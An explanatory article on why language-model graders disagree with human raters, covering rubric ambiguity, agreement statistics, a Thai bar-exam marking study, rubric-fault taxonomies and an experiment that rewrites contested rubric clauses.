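# Why language-model graders disagree with human raters: ambiguous rubrics, missing examples and conflated dimensions

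## How language models grade and how their agreement with people is measured

A language-model grader, also called an LLM judge, autorater or autograder, is a language model prompted to score outputs, usually those of another language model, against written criteria. Developers use graders because many outputs have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a test suite, but it can't tell whether a summary is faithful or advice is useful, and paying people to read thousands of outputs is slow and expensive. A rater is a person who scores the same outputs. The rubric consists of the written criteria and the descriptions of the score levels, and a criterion is a quality or requirement that gets its own score.

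A language-model grader replaces human raters, so people usually test it by measuring how often its scores match theirs. The scores often differ. Sometimes the model is at fault, but in many other cases the prompt can be read in several ways, leaves out something the raters knew, or asks for one score to cover two separate qualities.

### What goes into a grader and what comes out

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents grading as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to grade, C is the rest of the prompt, ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation. After choosing a model, the developer still has to write C.

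A full prompt contains the task (such as a user's question), the output to grade, the criteria, and a description of each score level. It may also include scored examples (sample outputs with the scores they should receive) and sometimes a reference answer. The prompt ends with an answer format that a program can read. The grader returns a number, a yes or no, a choice between two outputs, or a label from a list, often with a short explanation. For instance, the software described in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) requires a verdict of met, unmet or cannot assess on each criterion, plus a sentence or two citing evidence.

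Now take a prompt that leaves most of this out:

> Rate from 1 to 5 how clear and accurate the answer is.

This prompt has a scale and two criteria but no level descriptions or examples, and both criteria feed a single number. Prompts like this are fairly common. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a single-answer prompt that asks for one rating from 1 to 10 and lists six things to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They acknowledged that combining these into one metric was a limitation.

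Holistic scoring gives an answer one overall score, while analytic scoring gives each criterion its own score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a finer level, atomic scoring, which reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. With an analytic version of the faulty prompt, the grader would score clarity and accuracy separately. With an atomic version, it might check whether the answer defines every technical term it uses.

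A developer who wants a single score has to combine the analytic scores. In Autorubric, each criterion has a weight, and the software adds up the weights of the criteria that the output meets and divides by the total positive weight. Criteria with negative weights act as penalties. The chosen weights make the trade-off between clarity and accuracy explicit, whereas under holistic scoring the model makes that trade-off separately for each answer.

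### The faults in the prompt

The prompt doesn't say to whom an answer should be "clear". Suppose an answer about why bread rises mentions gluten, proofing and carbon dioxide without explaining them. A rater who pictures a baker reading it gives it a 5, and one who pictures a ten-year-old gives it a 2, though neither has misread the prompt. This is rubric ambiguity, meaning wording that lets careful readers score the same output differently. To check for it, developers can use the standard in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which is that two domain experts working independently would reach the same pass or fail verdict on a good task. The guide applies the same standard to the criteria for model graders.

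Ambiguous criteria can also leave a single rater undecided. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where criteria admit several valid interpretations, so that one person may think more than one rating is reasonable. An earlier version of that work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), separates three influences on the ratings people give: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and having to pick one option when several seem fine. To see the effect of the third, suppose every rater and the grader consider both a 3 and a 4 reasonable for the bread answer. If the people tend to choose the higher rating and the model tends to choose the lower one, the records will show consistent disagreement even though they all consider the same ratings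 reasonable.

The faulty prompt also doesn't define a score of 3, which could mean passable, average for this batch of answers, or right apart from one slip. Level descriptions help, and so can a scored example of a 3. Human raters often learn what a 3 means from a training session, a marked sample, or the other answers they have read. When raters rely on a rule or comparison group that isn't in the rubric text, they are using an unstated standard.

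Ambiguous wording in a rubric should make human raters disagree with one another. If the raters instead share a standard that the rubric doesn't state, they may agree closely with one another while the grader, which was never given that standard, differs from all of them.

Scored examples do not reliably fix a model's disagreements with human graders. Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini 3 Flash mark chemistry exam answers and compared its 819 yes-or-no decisions with human grades. Adding five scored examples raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 decisions but making 32 others wrong.

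The "and" in the rubric also joins two separate qualities, clarity and accuracy, and an answer can have one without the other. Suppose a clearly written answer wrongly says that yeast makes bread rise by releasing helium. A grader that averages the two qualities gives it about 3. A grader that treats accuracy as a precondition gives it 1, and one swayed by the prose might give it 4. A muddled but correct explanation could also get a 3, and then the developer can't tell from the score which answer needs its facts corrected and which needs clearer writing. Distinct qualities scored as if they were one are called conflated dimensions. The rubric may combine them, as here, or the grader may mix them even when the rubric keeps them apart, for instance through the halo effect (a later section gives measurements from student essays). To reduce the mixing, Autorubric scores each criterion in a separate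 call to the model, and Anthropic likewise suggests an isolated grader for each dimension.

### Model error and random variation

Some disagreement comes from model error, not the rubric. Zheng and colleagues give an example from elementary arithmetic. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, acting as grader, wrote out 100 + 90 + 90, put the total at $295, and judged the second assistant correct. Asked the same question on its own, GPT-4 answered $280. The criterion allowed only one verdict, so rewording "accurate" would not have helped. A reference solution did help. GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It failed in 14 of the 20 gradings, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had produced independently beforehand.

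It isn't always clear whether the grader or the rubric is at fault. A grader that ignores a badly placed instruction has made an error, but a better layout might have prevented it. If a careful person with only the text the grader received could defend a disputed score, the rubric is the first thing to check.

Random variation can be detected without human scores. The developer sends the identical prompt several times and checks whether the score changes. The amount of variation depends largely on temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1.

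Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise but doesn't correct a fault in the prompt, because every run uses the same ambiguous wording. A consistent grader also isn't necessarily a good one. Norman and colleagues tested graders on choosing the better of two answers. Among the 16 models whose repeat reliability they measured, the small model Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992. It also had the worst position bias, which is the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Across trials that showed each pair in both orders, it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

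### Statistics of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the grader and rater give the same score. It is easy to understand but has two serious flaws. It treats a 4 against a 5 as the same level of disagreement as a 1 against a 5, and it doesn't account for how often the grader and rater would match by chance.

When one verdict is much more common than the other, chance can account for most of the agreement between a grader and human raters. Suppose the raters and the grader each mark the same 100 answers pass or fail, and each passes 90. Both pass 83 of the answers, the raters alone pass 7, the grader alone passes 7, and both fail the remaining 3. They agree on 83 + 3 = 86 answers, or 86%.

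Cohen's kappa compares that figure with the agreement to expect if each side kept its pass rate but handed out its verdicts at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Two random markers with 90% pass rates would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low value fits what a developer would care about here: of the ten answers that the raters failed, the grader caught three. A grader that passed everything would do better on percent agreement, with 90%, and would score a kappa of 0.

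The same correction makes kappa hard to compare across datasets. If both sides had passed half the answers instead of nine in ten, 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. In safety tests, nearly every label can be the same, and kappa can then be low even when graders usually match. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement beside the corrected statistics. Readers need both numbers, and preferably the counts used to calculate them.

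Kappa also doesn't show whether a grader is stricter or more lenient than the human. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example with 40 joint passes, 30 joint fails, 10 items that only the human passed and 20 that only the grader passed. Agreement is 70% and kappa is 0.40, and the grader is lenient, passing 60 items to the human's 50. If the 10 and the 20 are swapped, the grader becomes strict, but both figures stay the same. The difference shows only in the four counts, or in metrics such as precision and recall that treat the two kinds of mistake separately.

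On a 1–5 scale, plain kappa, like percent agreement, treats a one-point miss the same as a four-point miss. Quadratically weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a one-point miss has a penalty of 1, a two-point miss 4, and a three-point miss 9. It equals one minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance. This suits ordered scores, but it can make a grader that is seldom exactly right look fairly good. The Autorubric paper tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On the four criteria with ordered levels, the grader matched the reference label exactly on 38% to 58% of items, depending on the criterion, and came within one level on 85% to 93%. Weighted kappa reached 0.72 on naturalness, one of those four. Near misses may not matter to someone ranking chatbots, but they will to someone who rejects every answer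 below 4. Weighted kappa also doesn't show whether the grader or the human raters scored higher.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is observed disagreement and D_e is expected disagreement. It handles any number of raters, copes with missing scores, and lets the analyst choose how to measure distance between labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) uses an ordinal distance for 3- and 5-point scales and a nominal one, where all mismatches count alike, for yes-or-no criteria. Because alpha describes the group as a whole, it does not identify which rater disagrees with the rest. If the group consists only of graders, a high alpha is evidence that they agree with each other but not that they agree with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* computes alpha over its five graders and measures agreement with humans separately.

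Kendall's tau measures only whether the grader and the human rater put items in the same order. It is the number of pairs of items they order the same way minus the number they order in reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties. Tau may be enough when the goal is to rank systems, but it doesn't show whether the scores themselves are right.

For example, raters might score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the grader scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. All six pairs of answers are in the same order, so tau is 1. Each of the grader's scores is exactly one point lower, so the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is also 1, but exact agreement is zero. The table compares this case with the pass/fail example.

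| Statistic | 100 pass/fail answers | Four answers, grader one point low |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 86% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | −0.23 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.23 (nominal) | 0.73 (ordinal) |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The second grader is severe, meaning it scores lower than the reference across items. The simplest statistic that exposes severity is the mean signed difference, which *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, defines as the graders' mean minus the humans' mean. Here it is −1. A rank correlation well above alpha also suggests severity, because the grader ranks the answers correctly but scores them at the wrong level. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared the two statistics for three graders and found them nearly identical, so a difference in severity could not explain why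 its graders disagreed. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applies this idea in a two-step test. A grader must first correlate with the human consensus, and its kappa must then fall within one standard deviation of the average kappa among human annotators. The grader in the four-answer case would easily pass the first step but fail the second.

The figures in the pass/fail column barely differ, which is expected. Drawing on classical results, Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b and two further coefficients are all equal for yes-or-no verdicts. Kappa also equals them when grader and rater have the same pass rate, as they do here, and falls below them as the rates diverge. Reporting three of these correlations for a pass/fail criterion therefore adds no evidence beyond the first. Rao and Callison-Burch advise settling the scale before choosing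 the statistic. For pass/fail criteria they recommend accuracy, kappa and at most one of the correlations, along with the four counts. For 1–5 scores they prefer weighted kappa or another measure that respects order.

They also warn about items the grader declines to score. A kappa of 0.7 from a grader that abstains on 40% of items is not comparable with a 0.7 from one that abstains on 5%, because the first grader may have skipped the hard items.

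### From one average to items, criteria and levels

Much of the confidence in language-model graders goes back to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six chatbots, and had GPT-4 do the same. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of first-turn comparisons, and two humans agreed with each other on 81%. When ties were included, and GPT-4's verdicts counted as ties if they changed with the order of the answers, the figures were 66% and 63%. Either way, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Its agreement with people ranged from 70% for closely matched pairs of chatbots to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. Later work examines the differences between items, criteria and score levels that such averages hide.

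Agreement rates need careful interpretation. Norman and colleagues reran MT-Bench with 21 graders in the spring of 2026 and found agreement of 0.79 to 0.85 but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the difference to chance, but chance can explain only part of it, because their agreement figure omits ties while kappa appears to include them. With the chance rate of one third that they assume, agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.77. The further drop to 0.51 for the best grader presumably comes from the ties, which are the close calls.

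To examine close calls, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) groups items by how much the human raters agreed and compares the grader with the humans in each group. It also questions pooling ratings into one label. If three raters give 1, 3 and 5, the median is 3, and a grader that answers 3 is counted as fully agreeing with the humans even though they disagreed with one another. The study therefore also treats the grader as one more rater and measures its agreement with each person separately.

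Combining criteria into one agreement score can also hide poor agreement on one of them. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with an easy criterion that most outputs meet, where kappa is 0.9, and a hard one that 5% of outputs meet, where kappa is 0.2. Kappa is about 0.85 if all the decisions are pooled, but 0.55 if the two criteria's kappas are averaged. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports weighted kappa for each criterion, along with each grader's exact accuracy and its offset, meaning how far its average level is above or below that of the labels.

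A grader can also agree well with the reference labels overall but poorly on a single score level. On the response-length criterion in the Autorubric chatbot test, the grader matched 81% of the reference labels. It identified 70% of the answers labelled too brief, but only 14% of those labelled too long.

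## A bar-exam rubric that allowed three readings of one omission

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 language models mark the same Thai bar-exam answers under the same official regulation. Three essays accounted for most of the disagreement among the examiners. The regulation has no rule for how many marks to deduct when a candidate omits a key legal citation, and one answer with that omission received scores from 1 to 8 out of 10.

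### The exam and the two phases

Candidates in the Thai bar exam write essays, and examiners certified by the Bar Council score each one from 0 to 10. The examiners have to decide whether the final answer matches an official model answer and how good the reasoning is. The regulation turns those two decisions into a range of scores:

| Reasoning | Final answer matches | Final answer differs |
|---|---|---|
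| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | – |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | – |

The regulation contains no definition of "acceptable" or "good" reasoning. Examiners rely on their training and on the papers they have marked before.

In the first phase, 42 law students and practitioners, along with eight language models, answered three questions on partnership and company law. The researchers copied the models' answers into ordinary exam booklets, and the examiners didn't know that any of the candidates were models. Each examiner marked all 50 answers to one question. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30, and the people averaged 12.0.

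For the second phase, the researchers chose five candidates and had all three examiners mark the candidates' 15 answers. They gave 26 models the same four documents the examiners had: the question, the regulation, the model answer and the essay. Each model returned a tier, a score and a written justification, without seeing any scored examples. The researchers held no joint practice session for the examiners, because it would have removed the differences in interpretation they wanted to study.

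### One missing section number

In the question that split the examiners, a company's shareholders replace its directors. The company registers the change, but the Royal Gazette hasn't published it yet. Two of the former directors then buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. In part (a), candidates must decide whether the seller can demand payment from the company. According to the model answer, the seller can, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code stops a company from using its directors' lack of authority as a defence against someone who dealt with them in good faith. Part (b) concerns a separate purchase by the new directors, which also binds the company. Each part is worth 5 points.

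The contested answer reaches the right conclusion on both parts. On part (a), the candidate argues that outsiders couldn't be treated as knowing about an unpublished change, that buying refrigerators falls within the company's purpose under Section 66, and that the law therefore protects the seller. The candidate never names Section 1023/1.

Examiner A considered that omission decisive and gave 1 point, which corresponds to a correct answer with unusable reasoning. Examiner B found the good-faith rule implicit in the argument and gave 7, and examiner C gave 8, both in the range for good reasoning. The three graders the researchers studied most closely (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) chose the middle tier, acceptable reasoning. They credited the argument but marked it down for the missing section.

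Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that all six noticed the same omission. A, B and the three graders name the section in their comments, while the paper summarizes C's comment only as "acceptable". Two more answers to the same question produced a similar split:

| | First contested answer | Second | Third | Average on the other 12 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5.50 |
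| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.25 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.08 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.21 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.25 |

On these three answers, A's average is more than five points below B's and C's, but on the other 12 it is less than a point below, so harsh marking alone doesn't explain the gap.

The missing rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Another clause of the regulation requires graders to score each issue in a question separately. Section 1023/1 matters only to part (a), so even a strict examiner could give full weight to part (b). If part (b) earned "good" and part (a) "unusable", the scaled total would be about 4 out of 10. A's score of 1 implies that A also marked part (b) very low or let the omission affect the whole answer. The graders' prompt included this clause, but they had to give a single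 tier for the whole essay, which combined the two issues.

### The same answers with 26 graders

Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the three examiners and 0.77 for the three main graders. Without the three contested answers, the figures were 0.73 and 0.79, so those three answers account for nearly all of the difference between the two groups. The estimates are rough because there are so few answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha of 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

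The researchers averaged each of the 26 graders' scores on the three contested answers, counting an average of 5 or more as agreement with B and C and 3 or less as agreement with A. By this rule, 22 graders agreed with B and C, three fell in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano agreed with A. The 22 include large and small models from many developers. Nano gave the first answer 5.5 and the other two 1 or below.

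The cut-off of 5 favors the majority reading, because a score of 5 or 6 means "acceptable" reasoning, which is the middle reading of the first answer and not the one B and C chose. Averages can also mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5 counts as in between because it averaged 4.83, but it gave each of the 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5.

The researchers say that all 29 raters agreed on the other 12 answers. Their figures don't support that, since the graders' averages on those answers range from 4.71 to 7.41. They are right that no grader matched A in giving all three contested answers a low score.

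### Whose reading counts as correct

If a developer had chosen a grader by comparing it with only one of these examiners, the choice of grader would have depended on which examiner the developer used. The table gives the correlation of four graders with each examiner over all 15 answers.

| Grader | With A | With B | With C | Average on the contested answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 7.33 |
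| Kimi K2.6 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 5.17 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 4.50 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 6.33 |

Of the 26 graders, GPT-5.5 Pro correlates best with B and Kimi K2.6 correlates best with A. Qwen 3.5 Plus ranks third when A is the reference and fourth from last when B is. How severe a grader looks also depends on the reference. Claude 4.6 Opus looks lenient against A, scoring 1.3 points higher on average, but slightly strict against B or C, scoring 0.4 points lower.

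A grader can also correlate highly with A and still score the omission differently. Kimi K2.6 averaged 5.17 on the contested answers and A averaged 1.33, but most of the correlation comes from the other essays.

Averaging the three examiners' scores doesn't resolve their disagreement, because B and C outweigh A. A developer who picks the grader closest to the average will tend to reject any grader that reads the regulation strictly. That might be the right decision, but the developer should make it knowingly, and the agreement score alone doesn't show that there was a decision to make.

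### Telling the kinds of disagreement apart

A split like this can have four causes, which need different repairs. One is an undefined term, such as "good" reasoning. The term applies to every essay, so it usually causes small differences on many answers. Another is a type of case for which the rubric has no rule. Raters can then agree on nearly everything and still differ by six points on one answer.

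A principled dispute, by contrast, would remain even if the rubric were clearer. A might believe that a lawyer who can't name the provision hasn't given a legal reason, while B might believe that a sound argument is enough. Finally, a careless rating comes from misreading the answer or the rubric, and the study seems to contain some of these too. On the second contested answer, Claude credited the candidate with relying on Section 1023/1, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro noted that the candidate hadn't named it. On the first, A and all three graders mention a citation of Section 1023, but the published translation cites only Section 66.

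The following test separates the four causes:

1. **Check the facts.** Ask each rater, without showing the other scores, which passages led to the score, and compare the replies with the answer itself. Correct any misreading and have the raters score again. If the disagreement disappears, it was carelessness.
2. **Change only the disputed feature.** Add the words "under Section 1023/1" to the essay and have everyone rescore it. If A goes from 1 to 7 and the others barely move, the omission caused the split. If A stays at 1, something else did, perhaps part (b).
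3. **Find the words that decided the score.** If the raters point to the same word in the rubric and explain it differently, the term is undefined. If nobody can point to any wording that covers the case, the rubric is silent on it.
4. **Write the missing rule both ways.** Have every rater score under a strict version and then under a lenient one. If the scores converge each time and nobody objects, the wording was the problem. If a rater objects that one version rewards the wrong thing, the dispute is about the standard, and whoever is responsible for the exam has to settle it.

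The second and fourth steps are more useful for language-model graders, because changes in the score are better evidence than a model's explanation, which may not describe what produced the score.

In the Thai case there is good evidence for a silent boundary, since the rubric has no rule for the omission. It could also be a principled dispute, which the study can't rule out because nobody asked A to mark under B's rule or B under A's. A later section covers experiments that rewrite ambiguous clauses, and another covers scoring when several answers are defensible.

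### How common faulty rubrics are

The bar exam has one regulation that many examiners have used, whereas developers of AI benchmarks often write a new rubric for every task, which gives them many more chances to leave something undefined. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults in such rubrics. Three experts critiqued 85 rubrics from five collections, some written by people and some by models, and revised their categories over four rounds until no new ones appeared.

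The first version of the taxonomy has eight faults. Two are forms of ambiguity: subjective wording that nothing in the rubric defines, such as "clear", and ungrounded checks, such as "totals are correct" with no answer key. A non-atomic criterion combines several requirements in one item. Rubrics can also omit a requirement, count one twice, or test for something wrong or too narrow. A hackable rubric gives top marks for padding, and a low-signal rubric gives similar scores to good and bad answers. Experts who labelled the same rubrics independently reached an average kappa of 0.64.

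Subjective wording appeared in 53% of the human-written rubrics and 87% of the model-written ones. Model graders and people disagreed more on rubrics with more faults, but the correlation was weak (0.16).

Qi and colleagues then tried to detect the faults automatically. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of faults that the detector finds. The best result was 0.86, for a model that looked for subjective wording. But subjective wording is common. The published percentages fit a set of 49 rubrics of which 36 have the fault, and a detector that flagged every rubric in such a set would score 0.85. The same model scored 0.64 on bundled criteria, 0.44 on ungrounded checks and zero on hackable rubrics.

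The latest version of the paper, under a new title beginning *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality*, no longer includes the 0.86 result. It lists nine rubric faults, because it splits "misaligned or rigid" in two, drops low signal and adds badly chosen weights. It also reports controlled experiments in which the researchers injected faults into 60 expert rubrics, 720 times in all, usually by having a model rewrite some of the criteria. They compared automatic quality measures before and after. For one measure, a panel of five model-simulated experts judged whether each criterion was essential to the task.

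Making criteria hackable lowered the panel's ratings by 2.83 standard deviations, and making them too rigid lowered them by 2.04. The ambiguity faults were much harder to detect. Removing the reference facts that a grader needs moved no measure by more than 0.32 standard deviations. Bundling criteria even raised the average relevance rating, so a developer who relies on that rating could make a rubric worse while believing it had improved. Using all the measures together, the researchers identified the injected fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a model asked directly. These measures are still unlikely to catch a gap like the one in the Thai regulation, because its wording looks relevant and complete until someone submits an answer that falls into the gap.

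Estimates of how common each fault is also depend heavily on how the faults are detected. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied the taxonomy to 1,135 physician-written criteria from the medical benchmark HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 flagged 40.7% of them as subjective and 29.6% as bundled. Requiring a majority of five models to agree lowered the figures to 16.4% and 11.3%. The models' average pairwise kappa was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault, when they identified faulty criteria, but 0.74 to 0.88 when they graded answers. Without labels from clinicians, it isn't possible to say which estimate is most accurate.

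Dixit and Hosseini showed that bundling changes scores. Some criteria award all their points if an answer meets "at least one of the following". When the researchers divided those points among separate items and regraded the same answers, scores in the affected conversations fell by 8.4 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the grader and by 15.9 with GPT-5.4. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points, because answers could now earn partial credit. The physicians may have wanted the original rules, so the first scores weren't necessarily wrong. In a separate comparison, splitting the criteria didn't change the ranking of six models scored by the same graders.

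### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

If a grader's verdict depends on the answer, the wording of the criterion shouldn't be enough to predict it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on HealthBench, which has physician-written criteria for medical conversations, and ResearchRubrics, which has criteria for research questions. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grade answers from several other models, then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion alone.

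One very common verdict inflates plain accuracy here, as it does percent agreement. On the main HealthBench set, always guessing that verdict is right 89.4% of the time for answers from the model Gemma, while the classifier's reported accuracy was 82.6%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on each of the two verdicts. Always guessing the common verdict then scores only 0.50. The classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers, so the wording does carry information about the verdict.

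That could happen without any fault in the rubric or the grader, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If a criterion requires an exact drug dose that most answers leave out, anyone could predict a fail from its text, and human raters would fail those answers too. The study has no human verdicts on the same answers, so it can't show whether the wording predicts the grader's mistakes or just the difficulty of the criterion.

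To try to rule out difficulty, Bagaria and colleagues had another model write two answers for each of 493 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The grader got both right in 37.7% of cases, got both backwards in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Coin flips would get both right 25% of the time, so 37.7% is a bad result even if some of the answers were poorly constructed.

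They also kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. This second test is harder to interpret because an answer can fail both versions of the criterion. For example, a reply that never mentions antibiotics fails both "recommends antibiotics" and "advises against antibiotics". Both tests used the same grader, a 7-billion-parameter model much weaker than the main graders in the bar-exam study, so the error rates may not carry over to stronger models.

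## Rewriting the clauses on which graders disagree

Most of the Thai examiners' disagreement came from one omission that the regulation doesn't cover. Developers would like to find such gaps in a rubric before they rely on it, preferably without paying for human scores. One way is to have several language models grade the same outputs, then rewrite the clauses on which they disagree. Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim tested this in October 2026 in *Agreement Without Alignment*. The rewriting clearly made the graders agree more with each other on one of three datasets, but Han and Kim found no improvement in agreement with people on any of them.

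### How the procedure chooses and edits clauses

The procedure starts with a rubric for one quality, such as the coherence of a summary. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric into sub-criteria with one requirement each. Five graders then mark a set of development outputs, none of which appear in the final test. The graders are Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. For each sub-criterion, a grader answers pass, fail or not applicable and explains its verdict in a sentence or two.

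A sub-criterion's disagreement rate is the share of grader pairs that give different verdicts. Five graders make ten pairs. If three graders pass an output and two fail it, six of the pairs disagree, and if the split is four to one, four pairs disagree. The procedure selects the sub-criteria with the highest rates, up to five per rubric and no more than half of the total.

The editor rewrites each selected clause once, using the clause itself, the outputs on which the graders disagreed and the graders' explanations. It is instructed not to add new requirements. Where possible, the procedure also attaches up to two pairs of examples, each with one output that all five graders passed and one that all five failed. The procedure uses no human scores at any stage.

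### Why the experiment needed a random-clause control

If agreement rises after an editor rewrites the disputed clauses, the reason could be that the rewrite settled what they mean. But longer wording and added examples might make graders agree more no matter which clauses are edited, and earlier research found that almost any edit of this kind can raise agreement.

Han and Kim therefore prepared a second edited rubric. They drew the same number of clauses at random from those the procedure had not selected, and the same editor rewrote them with the same prompt and rule for examples. Each version had 23 rewritten clauses across the three datasets. If the contested-clause version does better than the random-clause version, the choice of clauses made a difference. The procedure selects at most half the sub-criteria so that enough clauses remain for this control. In a rehearsal, taking the top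 five had left too few to draw from in 10 of the 11 rubrics.

Twelve of the contested clauses received examples, compared with 16 of the random ones. This difference should favor the control, so it can't explain a larger gain from the contested clauses.

### Results on three datasets

The researchers used three datasets that already had human scores:

- SummEval contains news summaries, which three experts scored from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
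- The HealthBench data consist of physicians' verdicts on whether a medical reply meets a criterion.
- USR Topical-Chat contains chatbot replies that three annotators scored on six qualities.

The test used six versions of each rubric, including the original and a one-step rewrite. It took 129,770 model requests and cost about $237.

Han and Kim fixed nine main comparisons before collecting any test scores. They also decided to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. They measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau for SummEval, Spearman's rank correlation for USR, and, for HealthBench, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

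| Dataset | Alpha among graders, contested minus original | Alpha among graders, contested minus random | Agreement with people, contested minus original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

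On SummEval, rewriting the clauses on which graders disagreed raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting random clauses left it at 0.572. The graders' disagreements were therefore a useful guide to where clearer wording would affect their grading, but their agreement with the experts barely changed.

The comparison with the original rubric combines the effects of two changes, because the procedure splits the rubric into a list of sub-criteria before rewriting any clauses. On SummEval, the list alone lowered tau from 0.501 to 0.480, a drop that could be chance. Rewriting the contested clauses raised it to 0.494, and rewriting random ones raised it to 0.516. Rewriting the contested clauses may therefore have helped a little, but less than rewriting clauses that hardly anyone disputed.

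The contested version also agreed less with people than the control did on all three datasets, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. The interval for each difference includes zero, though only barely on SummEval. If the two versions were equally good, all three differences would still have the same sign about one time in four, so this is weak evidence that the contested edits were worse.

### What the null results leave open

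The SummEval interval for agreement with experts runs from a loss of 0.037 to a gain of 0.021, so the failure to detect a change doesn't show that nothing changed. To show that the edits made no practical difference, Han and Kim would have needed an equivalence test, which they didn't run. In such a test, researchers choose the smallest difference they care about and check whether the whole interval lies within that margin on either side of zero. The SummEval interval would pass with a margin of 0.05, but it would extend past both ends of a margin of 0.02. The data are good evidence against a large improvement, but they don't show whether there was a small one.

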